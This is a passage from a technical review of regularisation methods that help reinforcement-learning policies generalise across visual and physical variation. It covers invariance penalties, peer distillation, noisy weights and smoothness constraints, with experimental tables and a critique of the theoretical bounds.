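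1. The physics and rewards are the same under both visual changes, so the returns can differ only if the agent reaches different states or takes different actions. Let $d_t$ be the total variation distance between the two distributions over states and actions at step $t$. The returns then differ by at most $2r_{\max}\sum_t\gamma^t d_t$.
2. The agent can differ at step $t$ because it is already in a different state, or because it chooses a different action in the same state. A different choice adds at most $\delta$ to $d_t$.
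3. Both episodes start in the same way, and each step adds at most $\delta$ to the difference between the distributions over states. After $t$ steps, these distributions differ by at most $t\delta$.
4. Therefore $d_t\le(t+1)\delta$. A total variation distance also never exceeds 1, which gives the first bound. The second drops this limit and uses $\sum_t(t+1)\gamma^t=1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

The bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful. With $\gamma=0.99$, $r_{\max}=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the simpler form gives $2\times0.01/0.01^2=200$. Returns always lie between −100 and 100, so they can never differ by more than 200 and the bound rules out nothing. The tighter form gives about 127. The simpler form guarantees a difference of at most 1 only if $\delta$ is at most 0.00005, or one different action in 20,000.

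The bound is this large because it has to cover tasks where one mistake has permanent effects. In a task that gives a reward of 1 per step until the first wrong action and −1 per step from then on, a policy that errs 1% of the time collects about 100 less reward than one that never errs, so the tighter bound of 127 is not far off. If each wrong action instead leads to only one reward of −1, the same error rate loses 2, but the same bound applies.

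It also limits only the difference between returns. A policy that ignores the picture has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and performs equally badly in every colour, so the penalty is useful only alongside the ordinary objective.

### Training on two pictures of each state

Slaoui and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{RL}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi}\,\mathbb E_{\phi}\big\lVert f_\theta(s)-f_\theta(\phi(s))\big\rVert_2^2.$$

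$\mathcal L_{RL}$ is the learning algorithm's usual loss. The features $f_\theta(s)$ are the activations of the network's last hidden layer. The penalty is the average squared distance between the features of a normal picture and those of a recoloured picture of the same state, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

One of their versions uses deep Q-learning (DQN), in which a network predicts the return that will follow each available action and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Training goes like this:

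1. Choose a reference appearance, such as a white background, and a set of other colours.
2. At the start of each episode, draw one colour from the set.
3. At each step, choose an action from the reference picture, usually the one with the highest predicted return and sometimes a random one.
4. Save the transition, along with a recoloured picture of the same state.
5. Draw a batch of saved transitions. Use the reference pictures to calculate the ordinary prediction error.
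6. Add $\lambda$ times the squared distance between the two sets of features, take a gradient step on the total, and continue from step 3.

Their policy-gradient version draws one colour for each recorded episode and adds the same penalty to the loss.

The agent acts only on reference pictures, but its network also processes the recoloured ones, so it is trained on as wide a range of colours as it would be under domain randomisation. The randomised agent has to learn from the rewards it earns in each colour, while the regularised agent is trained directly to ignore colour.

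### Pole balancing and a small grid

Slaoui and colleagues compared three agents on the pole-balancing task, where the randomised policy did well on some colours and badly on others. The normal agent trained on a white background only, the randomised agent on many background colours, and the regularised agent on white with the penalty. All three had the same training settings, number of steps and number of seeds (ten). Slaoui and colleagues ran the comparison with a small set of colours, covering one eighth of the cube of all red, green and blue combinations, and a large set covering half of it.

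The regularised agent learned about as quickly as the normal agent with either set of colours. The randomised agent learned more slowly on the small set and reached a lower score on the large one. The regularised agent also scored consistently well across the large set, although it was trained only on white.

To see how much colour affected the networks, Slaoui and colleagues took a sample of states, changed the background, and measured the standard deviation of the predicted return:

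| Agent | Standard deviation of predicted return across colours |
|---|---|
| Normal | 10.1 |
| Randomised | 6.2 |
| Regularised | 3.7 |

By this measure, randomisation reduced sensitivity to colour by 39% compared with normal training, and the penalty reduced it by 63%. So the complaint about high variance holds here only in comparison with the penalty. (These are predictions. The returns that the agents actually earned could vary by more or less.)

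The randomised agent may have learned slowly because its network represented each background colour separately, so training on one colour helped little with the others. In a two-dimensional plot, its features for pink and green backgrounds formed separate groups, while the regularised agent's features for the two colours were close together.

Slaoui and colleagues then used a three-by-three grid, where an agent moves up or right to reach a goal while avoiding a fire. Two routes are equally good. The agent observes its position and an irrelevant number, either 5 or −5. Agents trained with randomisation took the same route for both numbers in 86% of cases, and agents trained with regularisation did so in 100%.

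This shows that the penalty makes behaviour more consistent, but the inconsistency did not hurt performance, because both routes were optimal and both kinds of agent solved the task easily. Slaoui and colleagues plausibly argue that inconsistency could matter in harder environments, where an agent needs to recognise that different-looking domains are the same, but the grid experiment cannot test this.

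The grid is better for checking the theory because it is small enough to calculate the Lipschitz constant exactly. Slaoui and colleagues trained 20 agents for each of several values of $\lambda$. Larger values reduced both the measured difference in returns between the two numbers and the bound calculated from the Lipschitz constant.

### Car racing

Their hardest test was a racing game with images as input, in which part of the background could take any colour in the cube. They used PPO with five seeds. The table shows mean returns with 95% confidence intervals:

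| Training | Original colours | All colours |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 554 ± 68 | 60 ± 53 |
| Randomised | −17 ± 33 | −35 ± 9 |
| EPOpt (training on below-average domains) | −14 ± 28 | −7 ± 47 |
| Dropout | 696 ± 107 | 154 ± 86 |
| Weight decay | 692 ± 55 | 61 ± 15 |
| Penalty, $\lambda=10$ | 622 ± 81 | 324 ± 51 |
| Penalty, $\lambda=50$ | 640 ± 40 | 553 ± 80 |

With $\lambda=50$, the regularised agent lost 14% of its return when the colours changed, while the normal agent lost 89%. The stronger penalty greatly improved performance across colours without lowering the return in the original environment.

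Weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights much as L2 regularisation does, improved driving in the original colours but made no difference in the others. Dropout helped a little across colours, although its interval overlaps that of normal training. Neither method specifies which differences between pictures are irrelevant, so there is little reason to expect either to stop the network depending on background colour.

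The randomised agent didn't learn to drive, even in the original colours, so its result is not evidence that randomisation makes a trained driver cautious or uneven. Its return across all colours has the narrowest confidence interval in the table because it failed so consistently. As with Tiboni and colleagues' box-pushing task, the range was too wide to learn from scratch by uniform sampling. DORAEMON solved that problem by widening the range gradually, which might have worked here too. Another useful comparison would have been a randomised agent that started from the normal agent's weights. The experiment shows that the penalty beats plain uniform randomisation on this task, but without either comparison we can't tell whether it would beat a better form of randomisation.

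### Colours outside the training range

The penalty trains the network to ignore only the changes it includes. Slaoui and colleagues took the pole-balancing agents trained on half of the colour cube and tested them on greys from white to black. The darker half of these greys lay outside the training range. The regularised agent did better than the randomised one inside the range, but both did poorly far outside it.

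In another experiment, Slaoui and colleagues trained agents on very dark and very light backgrounds, with none in between. The regularised agent's features stayed much more alike across the full range of greys than the randomised agent's did. So the penalty may help with colours between those seen in training, even though it does not help with colours outside that range. The researchers did not report the corresponding returns.

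They conclude that the range should contain the target environment and be as wide as possible. This is reasonable advice for appearance, because the regularised agent trained equally well with the small and large sets of colours.

### Penalising features or outputs

Aractingi, Dance and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Generalization of Visual Navigation Policies Using Invariance Regularization*, proposed a similar method at about the same time. In VizDoom, a first-person game environment with hundreds of surface textures, they found that agents could overfit even when trained in several environments at once. They added a penalty that discourages the policy from changing its action when only the textures change, which improved performance in environments not used for training. Their penalty applies to the network's output, while Slaoui and colleagues' applies to the last hidden layer.

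Slaoui and colleagues suspected an output penalty would interfere with learning and tested one on the pole-balancing task with ten seeds. Stronger output penalties made the agent's scores more consistent across colours but harmed training. With their own feature penalty, changing $\lambda$ affected only generalisation.

A policy that takes the best action in every colour incurs no output penalty and loses no return, so the trade-off must arise during training. Suppose the agent has just learned from a white background that it should push left, but its output for a blue background hasn't changed yet. An output penalty pulls the two outputs towards each other, which corrects the blue output but partly undoes the change to the white one. A stronger penalty therefore slows the reward-driven update more. With a feature penalty, the reward alone trains the final layer, so the network can still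 change its decisions quickly once its features are useful.

This explanation is reasonable but unproven, since a feature penalty can also pull good features back towards bad ones. The scale of the two penalties may matter as well. If the comparison used deep Q-learning, like the other pole-balancing experiments, the outputs were predicted returns, which can be large. The same $\lambda$ could then penalise outputs much more strongly than features. Aractingi and colleagues' method is somewhat different, because it constrains a policy's actions rather than predicted returns.

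A recent experiment shows that an output penalty need not harm training. *What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The simulated robot had to place an object on a plate among other objects. All training varied the objects and table textures, so the baseline, ordinary PPO, already included visual randomisation.

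For each image, Peng and colleagues made a second one with the irrelevant objects removed and a different background. They then penalised the difference between the model's action distributions for the two images, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They also tried a sensitivity term, which rewards the model, up to a cap, for changing its action distribution when the target object moves.

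These are the success rates for one of the models, $\pi_{0.5}$, in conditions that it had not met in training, in per cent:

| Training | Table texture | Lighting | Target position and angle | Clutter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 46.3 |
| With invariance penalty | 72.9 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| With sensitivity term | 64.0 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
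| With both | 80.2 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 62.9 |

The invariance penalty accounts for most of the improvement. It even helped when the target's position and angle changed, although the model has to react to those changes. Performance also improved under new lighting, even though the paired images did not vary the lighting. It remained well above the baseline when Peng and colleagues set the penalty's strength to four times its best value.

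The experiments showed little sign of a trade-off in familiar conditions. In a separate test with different camera angles, the full method succeeded 70.4% of the time within the training range, compared with 71.0% for PPO. At an unfamiliar angle of 28 degrees, it succeeded 32.9% of the time, compared with 20.6% for PPO. With the other model, OpenVLA, the full method reached 90% success in a familiar scene after about 80 training steps, compared with about 240 for PPO.

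Two differences from the pole-balancing experiment may explain this. The models could already do the task to some extent before the penalty was applied, so there were useful actions to keep consistent. Peng and colleagues also treat the output for the altered image as a fixed target, which stops the penalty from changing both outputs at once. They did not test whether either choice prevents the trade-off. Each result averages three training runs with 128 test episodes per run, so the large gains are more informative than the small differences between variants.

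### Randomising a layer of the network

*Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) combines a feature penalty with an extra layer at the front of the network that gets new random weights at every training iteration. The layer changes colours and textures but mostly preserves shapes and positions, and it requires no access to the simulator's graphics. The agent receives the original picture 10% of the time, because training only on altered ones can make learning harder. During testing, the policy averages its action probabilities over ten random versions of the layer.

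Their penalty, the squared distance between the last hidden layer's features for the original and altered pictures, is nearly the same as Slaoui and colleagues'. But the policy also acts on the altered pictures and learns from the resulting rewards, so the penalty is added to randomised training.

In their smallest test, the agent trained on one level of CoinRun, a platform game in which it has to reach a coin. They then changed the background. These are success rates in per cent, with standard deviations over three runs for the new backgrounds:

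| Training | Original background | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 34.6 ± 4.5 |
| Dropout | 100 | 25.3 ± 12.0 |
| L2 regularisation | 98.3 | 34.1 ± 5.4 |
| Colour jitter (the best standard augmentation) | 100 | 43.1 ± 1.4 |
| Random layer | 95.0 | 76.7 ± 1.3 |
| Random layer and feature penalty | 100 | 78.1 ± 3.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the random layer. Adding the penalty raised success on new backgrounds by only 1.4 percentage points, too small a difference to establish with three runs. The features became slightly more alike across backgrounds by a separate measure, but those differences were also small compared with the spread.

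Together with Slaoui and colleagues' results, this suggests that the value of a feature penalty depends on what else the agent learns from. In Slaoui and colleagues' method, the other colours influence the network only through the penalty. In Lee and colleagues' method, the penalty adds less because the policy already learns from an endless supply of altered pictures. Peng and colleagues' baseline falls in between, because it varied appearance but drew objects and textures from limited sets.

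Lee and colleagues also compared their full method with domain randomisation:

| Task | PPO, one environment | PPO, randomised environments | Random layer and penalty, one environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in a 3D maze | 55.4 ± 33.2 | 218.3 ± 99.2 (16 environments) | 358.2 ± 81.5 |
| Lifting a block with a simulated arm | 59.2 ± 31.9 | 168.8 ± 155.8 (25 environments) | 356.8 ± 15.4 |

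(Scores are total rewards in environments with new textures or colours, with standard deviations over three runs.)

Domain randomisation earned roughly three to four times the reward of training in one environment, but its results on the robot task varied greatly between runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to domain randomisation, because its 25 fixed environments offer much less variety than a random layer that changes at every iteration. The result therefore supports using more varied pictures at least as much as it supports the penalty.

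### From a worst-case constant to an average penalty

Slaoui and colleagues justify their loss by the Lipschitz constant, which is a maximum over all states and all pairs of colours, but their penalty is an average over the states the agent visits and the colours it draws. If the features match for 99% of colours and are completely wrong for the rest, the penalty can be small while the constant stays large. The small grid could hardly reveal this problem, because it had only two appearances and a few states.

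The average includes only states from episodes in the reference environment. If the agent makes a mistake in a new colour, it may reach a state it never visited during training, where the penalty did not apply. The bound covers these states because it takes the maximum over all states.

The penalty also measures distance between features, while the bound depends on distance between action probabilities. A network can often halve all the features in its last hidden layer and double the weights that follow, which cuts the penalty by three quarters without changing the policy. A small penalty therefore doesn't by itself prove that a policy is robust, although returns also became more consistent in the experiments, which suggests that training does more than rescale the features.

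Other theory gives some support to penalising changes in features when appearance changes. In *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied policies trained in a clean environment and tested with visual distractions. They derived bounds on the resulting change in return and concluded that the most important factor is the distance between the network's representations with and without the distraction. Their experiments on a standard benchmark agreed with this.

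Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, argue for constraining the actions themselves. They state that the loss of return is at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in the training and test environments, and $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage (how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average). Because $\alpha$ is squared, small differences in behaviour would be almost harmless.

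But the formula cannot be right in general. One counterexample is a task in which the right action earns 1 at the next step, the wrong action earns 0, and neither has any lasting effect. With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that chooses wrongly 0.1% of the time loses 0.099, while the formula allows a loss of only 0.02. The loss in this task is proportional to $\alpha$, as in Slaoui and colleagues' bound. Sun and colleagues' method did outperform earlier ones on several benchmarks, but it combines an action penalty with other new components, so the gains do not show how much the penalty contributed.

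### What the penalty requires

These paired methods all need two images of the same state. A simulator can often provide them easily, though drawing and processing the extra images takes more computation. A real robot cannot repeat a moment with a different background, so the designer would have to edit the recorded image. Peng and colleagues separated the robot and objects from the background using exact outlines from the simulator. They suggest that an image-segmentation model could supply the outlines for real images, but they did not test how errors in the outlines would affect the result.

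The designer also has to know which visual changes are irrelevant. If the agent has to collect red objects and avoid green ones of the same shape, a penalty for reacting to colour would remove the information it needs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method could fail in such a case. In a milder version, their agent still learned to collect gold coins and avoid silver ones, but it could use the coins' locations to tell them apart. Slaoui and colleagues avoided the difficulty by recolouring only backgrounds. Their tasks were small, and changes in one background colour are much simpler than the shadows, reflections and clutter that a robot's camera would record.

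Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, tried a penalty that does not require paired pictures. It compares two randomly chosen observations, with features $z_i$ and $z_j$, and trains the network so that

$$\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1\ \approx\ |\hat R(z_i)-\hat R(z_j)|+\gamma\,W_2(\hat P_i,\hat P_j).$$

Here $\hat R$ is a learned prediction of the reward, $\hat P_i$ and $\hat P_j$ are learned predictions of what happens next, and $W_2$ measures the distance between those predictions. Two observations should therefore have similar features if they lead to similar rewards and similar futures, whatever they look like. The network can still represent colour when it predicts reward, because it then counts as a difference between observations.

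Mozifian and colleagues added this penalty to training that already used visual randomisation and data augmentation. They tested the policies on five simulated robot-arm tasks with new colours and textures, using ten seeds. Without the penalty, policies overfitted to the training environments and did not solve the tasks in the new ones. The penalty improved generalisation, although no method reliably solved the window-opening task.

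They also tested the best policy from each method on a real arm that had to reach a target. The policy with the penalty succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, a variant with an additional penalty in 7, and the policy with neither in 5. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 8 versus 5 about a third of the time, so the simulation results are stronger evidence.

The improvement required careful tuning. Performance depended on the task and on the settings chosen for it. The additional penalty discourages the network's prediction errors from differing between environments, and its weight ranged from 0.13 to 0.8 across tasks. The penalty made training unstable, probably because it was very large early on. Slaoui and colleagues did not have this problem with their simpler penalty, but they tested it on easier tasks with much simpler visual changes.

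## Simulation experiments: regularisation when the physics varies

Slaoui and colleagues could safely penalise a policy for reacting to the background, but penalising it in the same way for reacting to friction or mass could remove behaviour it needs. Researchers have therefore tried weaker penalties for varying physics, which still let the policy respond to what it observes.

### How return changes as the ranges widen

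Zhao and Hospedales (2020), in *Robust Domain Randomised Reinforcement Learning through Peer-to-Peer Distillation*, began by measuring how the width of the randomisation affects PPO. They describe the width by a single number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, which sets the ranges of five properties:

| Property | $\epsilon=0.2$ | $\epsilon=0.5$ | $\epsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind force | −1 to 1 | −2.5 to 2.5 | −5 to 5 |
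| Gravity | ±5% | ±12.5% | ±25% |
| Friction | ±6% | ±15% | ±30% |
| Robot mass | ±10% | ±25% | ±50% |
| Shift in starting position | up to 0.2 | up to 0.5 | up to 1 |

Policies were trained at many randomisation widths on two simulated robots, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant", with eight seeds. As the width increased, the training return fell steadily, while the return in a fixed held-out test rose at first and then fell.

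The drop in training return is hard to interpret because each policy's return is measured over its own training range. A wider range may contain harder domains, force the policy to compromise more, or make training noisier. The held-out test is more informative because it is the same for every policy, so harder test conditions cannot explain the later drop.

In the published version, Zhao and Hospedales (2021) tested at a width of 0.5, and PPO's test return fell rapidly once the training width passed about 0.5. Widening the training range further only adds domains that the test doesn't contain. The theory roughly predicts this drop, since a wider distribution gives less weight to the test domains, but poor training would produce the same curve.

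### Peer-to-peer distillation

Zhao and Hospedales suspected the noise that diverse domains add to the gradient. In their remedy, several policies, called workers, learn in different domains and imitate one another. (Distillation means training one network to reproduce another's outputs.) The method measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\right],$$

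which is zero if the action distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and infinite if $p$ includes actions that $q$ never takes. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it is the squared difference of their means divided by $2\sigma^2$.

Training works like this:

1. Start $K$ workers with the same weights. Each has its own policy and critic.
2. Draw a random domain for each worker.
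3. Let each worker collect data in its domain with its own policy.
4. On the states that a worker visited, compute the ordinary PPO loss and the KL divergence between its policy and each of its peers' policies.
5. Take gradient steps on the combined loss, and update the critic on the worker's own data.
6. Return to step 2 and draw new domains.

The loss for worker $i$ in domain $\xi_i$ is

$$\mathcal L_i=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta_i;\xi_i)+\frac{\alpha}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_i,\,\xi_i}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

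where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The workers share their weights but not their recorded data, and at the end any of them can serve as the final policy.

Zhao and Hospedales tested the method with two workers and eight seeds on five simulated robots: Walker, Ant, Humanoid, Hopper and HalfCheetah. They trained at a width of 0.2 and tested at widths up to 1. They tuned each method separately. Every method used 4,096 simulation steps per iteration in total, so using two workers did not provide more data.

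The peer-trained policies generally did better than PPO and the other methods on the wider tests. When Zhao and Hospedales varied the training width and tested at 0.5, the peer-trained policies maintained their test return over much wider training ranges than PPO did.

The return in training improved much less. The 2020 version says peer training was generally better than the alternatives on this measure too, but the published version calls it only "similar or asymptotically slightly better". Both methods' training returns fell together as the ranges widened. So there is little sign that uniform sampling with PPO had missed a much better average return. Among policies with similar training returns, the peer penalty seems mainly to have favoured those that do better outside the training conditions.

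Two control experiments make it less likely that just any penalty on the policy would have worked as well. On Humanoid, Zhao and Hospedales trained a single policy with a KL penalty for moving away from its earlier version, and it generalised worse than the peer-trained policies. On Walker, they trained PPO with a bonus for keeping its actions random, at 11 strengths. A moderate bonus helped, but the peer-trained policy had a higher test return, and its actions were fairly low in randomness.

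They also measured gradient variance on Ant and Humanoid by splitting each batch of 4,096 steps into 64 parts and comparing the gradients from each. The variance was lower with peer training. However, they describe PPO as drawing one domain per iteration. If the measured batches followed that rule, the measurement captured only noise within a domain, not disagreement between domains. The result supports the idea that peer training steadies the gradient, but doesn't establish that diverse domains caused the noise.

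Adding workers may not help if each one then collects too few steps. On Ant, four workers did better than two when each collected 2,048 steps per iteration. When the total was fixed at 4,096 steps, each of the four collected only 1,024, which was too few to learn well.

### Why the workers agree when their domains need different actions

Suppose the reward for an action $a$ is $-(a-1)^2$ in domain A and $-(a+1)^2$ in domain B, so the best actions are 1 and −1. The policy cannot observe the domain. Two workers draw actions from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty has strength $\alpha$.

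If each worker stayed in its own domain, their mean actions would settle at $1/(1+\alpha)$ and $-1/(1+\alpha)$, or 0.5 and −0.5 when $\alpha=1$. Ignoring the constant loss from random actions, each worker would then earn −0.25 in its own domain and −2.25 in the other, an average of −1.25. A policy that always chose 0 would earn −1 in both, so partial agreement produces a worse general policy than a full compromise.

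But in Zhao and Hospedales' method, the workers draw new domains at every iteration. Each worker trains in A half the time and in B half the time, so its expected gradient leads to an action of 0 whatever the value of $\alpha$. In this example the workers agree because their domains change, and the penalty only keeps them close together during training. In a deep network, which may have many solutions with similar returns, the penalty can also affect which one the workers reach.

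The method therefore cannot recover the return a policy loses by not knowing its domain. In the example, a policy that knew the domain would earn 0, while both peer-trained workers earn −1.

The penalty applies only when the workers receive the same state. A robot on a slippery floor soon has a different state from one on a rough floor, because its foot moves faster after contact. The workers can therefore respond to a sliding foot in the same way and still behave differently on the two floors. The conflict is worst when the physics differs but the current state does not reveal it. Zhao and Hospedales used feed-forward networks without memory, so their workers could not use earlier movements to distinguish such domains.

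### Shared policies and periodic merging

Zhao and Hospedales compared their method with two earlier ones that handle conflict differently. Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, designed theirs for training on several tasks at once. Each task $i$ has its own policy $\pi_i$, and all of them stay close to a shared policy $\pi_0$. Training maximises

$$\sum_i\mathbb E_{\pi_i}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(R_i(s_t,a_t)-c_{\mathrm{KL}}\log\frac{\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}-c_{\mathrm{Ent}}\log\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)\right)\right].$$

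The term with $c_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalises a task policy for diverging from the shared policy, and the term with $c_{\mathrm{Ent}}$ rewards random actions. Without that reward, all the policies could copy the solution to an easy task before exploring the harder ones.

The shared policy learns to match the average of the task policies' action probabilities. As *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (2023) explains, the KL term grows without limit if a task policy uses an action that the shared policy excludes. The shared policy therefore assigns some probability to roughly everything the task policies do. This is useful if each task keeps its own policy. But a robot in an unknown domain needs a single policy, and one that turns left half the time because half of the domains require it may not be a good one.

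Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Divide-and-Conquer Reinforcement Learning*, aimed for a single policy from the start. Their tasks varied the starting positions, goals or terrain, but not the basic physics. The method sorts the starting states into groups, usually four, and trains a local policy on each. It penalises the KL divergence between every pair of local policies, on the states from both. Every 50 or 100 iterations, it trains one central policy to imitate all the local ones, then restarts each local policy from the central one.

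On two of their tasks, these were the average returns of the single final policy, with standard deviations over five seeds (TRPO is an algorithm similar to PPO):

| Training | Picking up a block | Climbing stairs |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO on all starting states | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 564 ± 61 |
| Distral | 23.0 ± 5.0 | 616 ± 121 |
| Local policies merged without a KL penalty | 16.9 ± 5.2 | 1,087 ± 197 |
| Full method | 55.3 ± 6.3 | 1,138 ± 72 |

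On the stairs, different step heights require different gaits. TRPO learned long strides that worked on low steps but made the robot trip on high ones, because the low steps provided a stronger reward signal. The full method learned to stride up low steps and jump up high ones. The KL penalty did not prevent it from learning both gaits, because the robot could observe the height of the next step and the local policies could converge on a rule that depended on that height.

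Most of the gain on the stairs came from training separately and merging, since the version without a penalty did nearly as well. The penalty mattered far more for picking up the block. In a separate comparison on that task, the final local policies, each used in its own group, averaged 56.6, only slightly more than the merged policy. So merging loses little when the policy can observe what it needs. This may not hold for friction or mass, which a robot usually can't observe directly.

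In Zhao and Hospedales' tests with varying physics, both methods usually generalised less well than peer-to-peer distillation. The researchers adapted divide-and-conquer by drawing every worker's domains from the same distribution instead of sorting the domains into groups. This makes the comparison fair in terms of prior knowledge, but also removes the grouping that made each local policy's problem easier.

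### Noise in the weights

Another approach makes the policy tolerate errors in its own actions, without using other domains. In *Regularized Parameter Uncertainty for Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moure, Cheng and colleagues (2024) replace each weight in the policy network with a normal distribution that has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The policy draws new weights at every time step, and training adjusts both $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$.

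Left alone, training tends to shrink the noise towards zero, because a precise network does better in the environment where it is trained. The usual remedy keeps each distribution close to a fixed one centred on zero, but this also pulls the means towards zero and can stop the network from learning. Moure and colleagues instead limit the signal-to-noise ratio $|\mu_i|/\sigma_i$:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SNR}}=\sum_i\left[\max\left(\frac{|\mu_i|}{\sigma_i}-\Omega,\ 0\right)\right]^2.$$

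With $\Omega=10$, the value used in the main experiments, a weight with a mean of 2 is penalised if its standard deviation is below 0.2. Large weights are therefore allowed as long as they are noisy enough. The critic's weights have no noise, because a noisy critic would make training unstable.

They trained with PPO in one base environment per task and then changed the physics. The tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot), and walking with four legs or two. The changes affected lengths, masses and motor strength in the first two tasks, and leg length, joint damping and friction in the walking tasks. Moure and colleagues tested every combination of values on a grid, with ten seeds each. These are the average scores over the whole grid:

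| Training | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Quadruped | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 530 | 161 | 671 | 213 |
| Dropout | 598 | 149 | 714 | 181 |
| Weight decay | 643 | 214 | 702 | 211 |
| Bonus for random actions | 662 | 145 | 540 | 301 |
| Information bottleneck | 623 | 303 | 716 | 255 |
| Noisy weights, no limit | 534 | 247 | 739 | 250 |
| Noisy weights with limit | 670 | 422 | 750 | 311 |

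(An information bottleneck restricts how much the network's features reveal about the observation.)

The full method scored 12% higher than an ordinary network on the quadruped, 27% higher on the cart-pole, 46% higher on the walker and 2.6 times as high on Acrobot. It beat the best alternative on each task by only 1% to 3%. On Acrobot, that alternative combined noisy weights with dropout and scored 414. The full method's main advantage is consistency, since the bonus for random actions nearly matched it on two tasks but did worse than an ordinary network on the other two.

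The method may work because an error in the weights has some of the same effects as a change in the physics. If the network's output is 10% too large, the robot moves much as it would with a stronger motor, so a policy that tolerates one may tolerate the other. There was little sign that caution hurt performance on the cart-pole, where the method did as well as an ordinary network or better in nearly all the conditions that Moure and colleagues plotted. The exceptions included very light poles, which neither policy could balance.

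The best limit varied by task, with Acrobot needing a lot of noise and the quadruped little. The walker was the most sensitive to the choice of limit. In 30 ten-second trials on a physical cart-pole, Moure and colleagues report a success rate 43% higher than the best existing method's, although the average reward was only slightly higher.

They did not compare their method with domain randomisation. Their results show that regularisation can reduce brittleness when the designer has only one simulated environment, but not whether it works better than varying that environment or would help a policy that already trains on varied physics.

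### Smoothness penalties in walking robots

Designers of walking robots often combine regularisation with domain randomisation. Simulated motors can usually change their torque instantly, so policies learn to rely on abrupt changes that real motors can't produce (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025, *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*). The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the action differs from the previous one.

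Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, penalise the network directly for reacting too sharply to its input. *DAMP* (2026), a recent method for training humanoid robots, adds the same penalty to PPO:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GP}}=\mathbb E_{s,a}\Big[\big\lVert\nabla_s\log\pi(a\mid s)\big\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

For a policy whose actions are normally distributed with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, this works out as

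$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GP}}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E_s\Big[\big\lVert\nabla_s\mu(s)\big\rVert^2\Big],$$

with the squares summed over all actions and inputs. The penalty therefore grows with the steepness of the policy's response. It also falls by three quarters if $\sigma$ doubles, so a network that can adjust its own randomness can reduce the penalty without becoming any smoother on average.

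This penalty can remove reactions that some domains require, even though it compares nearby states in the same domain and does not directly force the policy to treat different domains alike. For example, in the system $x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t$, the controller $u_t=kx_t$ has steepness $|k|$. If $a=1.1$, a steepness just above 0.1 is enough for stability, but if $a=1.5$, it must be above 0.5. A penalty that keeps the steepness at 0.3 gives a controller that stabilises the first domain but not the second.

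*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that the penalty in earlier work also limits the policy's sensitivity equally in every input direction. A walking robot, however, may need to react sharply to a slipping foot and hardly at all to noise in an arm sensor.

Shin and colleagues limit steepness in another way, with spectral normalisation, which restricts how much each layer of the network can magnify its input.

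Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, note that both of these methods limit the policy's overall sensitivity, not physical quantities such as joint acceleration. They compared several ways of making a simulated humanoid move smoothly. Their own method sets separate limits for the upper and lower body on how fast actions, joint speeds and other quantities may change or grow. When a movement comes within 30% of a limit, the training algorithm starts to discount the rewards that follow, as if the episode might end there. All the policies trained with domain randomisation:

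| Training | Steps with excessive leg acceleration | Error in speed (m/s) | Return for following commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light penalty on changes in action | 5.10% | 0.28 | 39.0 |
| Gradient penalty $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GP}}$ | 2.09% | 0.28 | 30.7 |
| Stronger penalty on changes in action | 0.16% | 0.30 | 36.0 |
| Separate limits | 0.16% | 0.30 | 35.0 |
| Separate limits, sharper penalty | 0.03% | 0.35 | 35.0 |

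Return for following commands was 21% lower with the gradient penalty than with the light penalty, 8% lower with the stronger penalty on actions, and 10% lower with the separate limits. The gradient penalty also produced the jerkiest leg movements. Its average error in speed was no higher than with the light penalty, so worse average tracking can't fully explain its low return. Occasional large errors or early falls might explain it.

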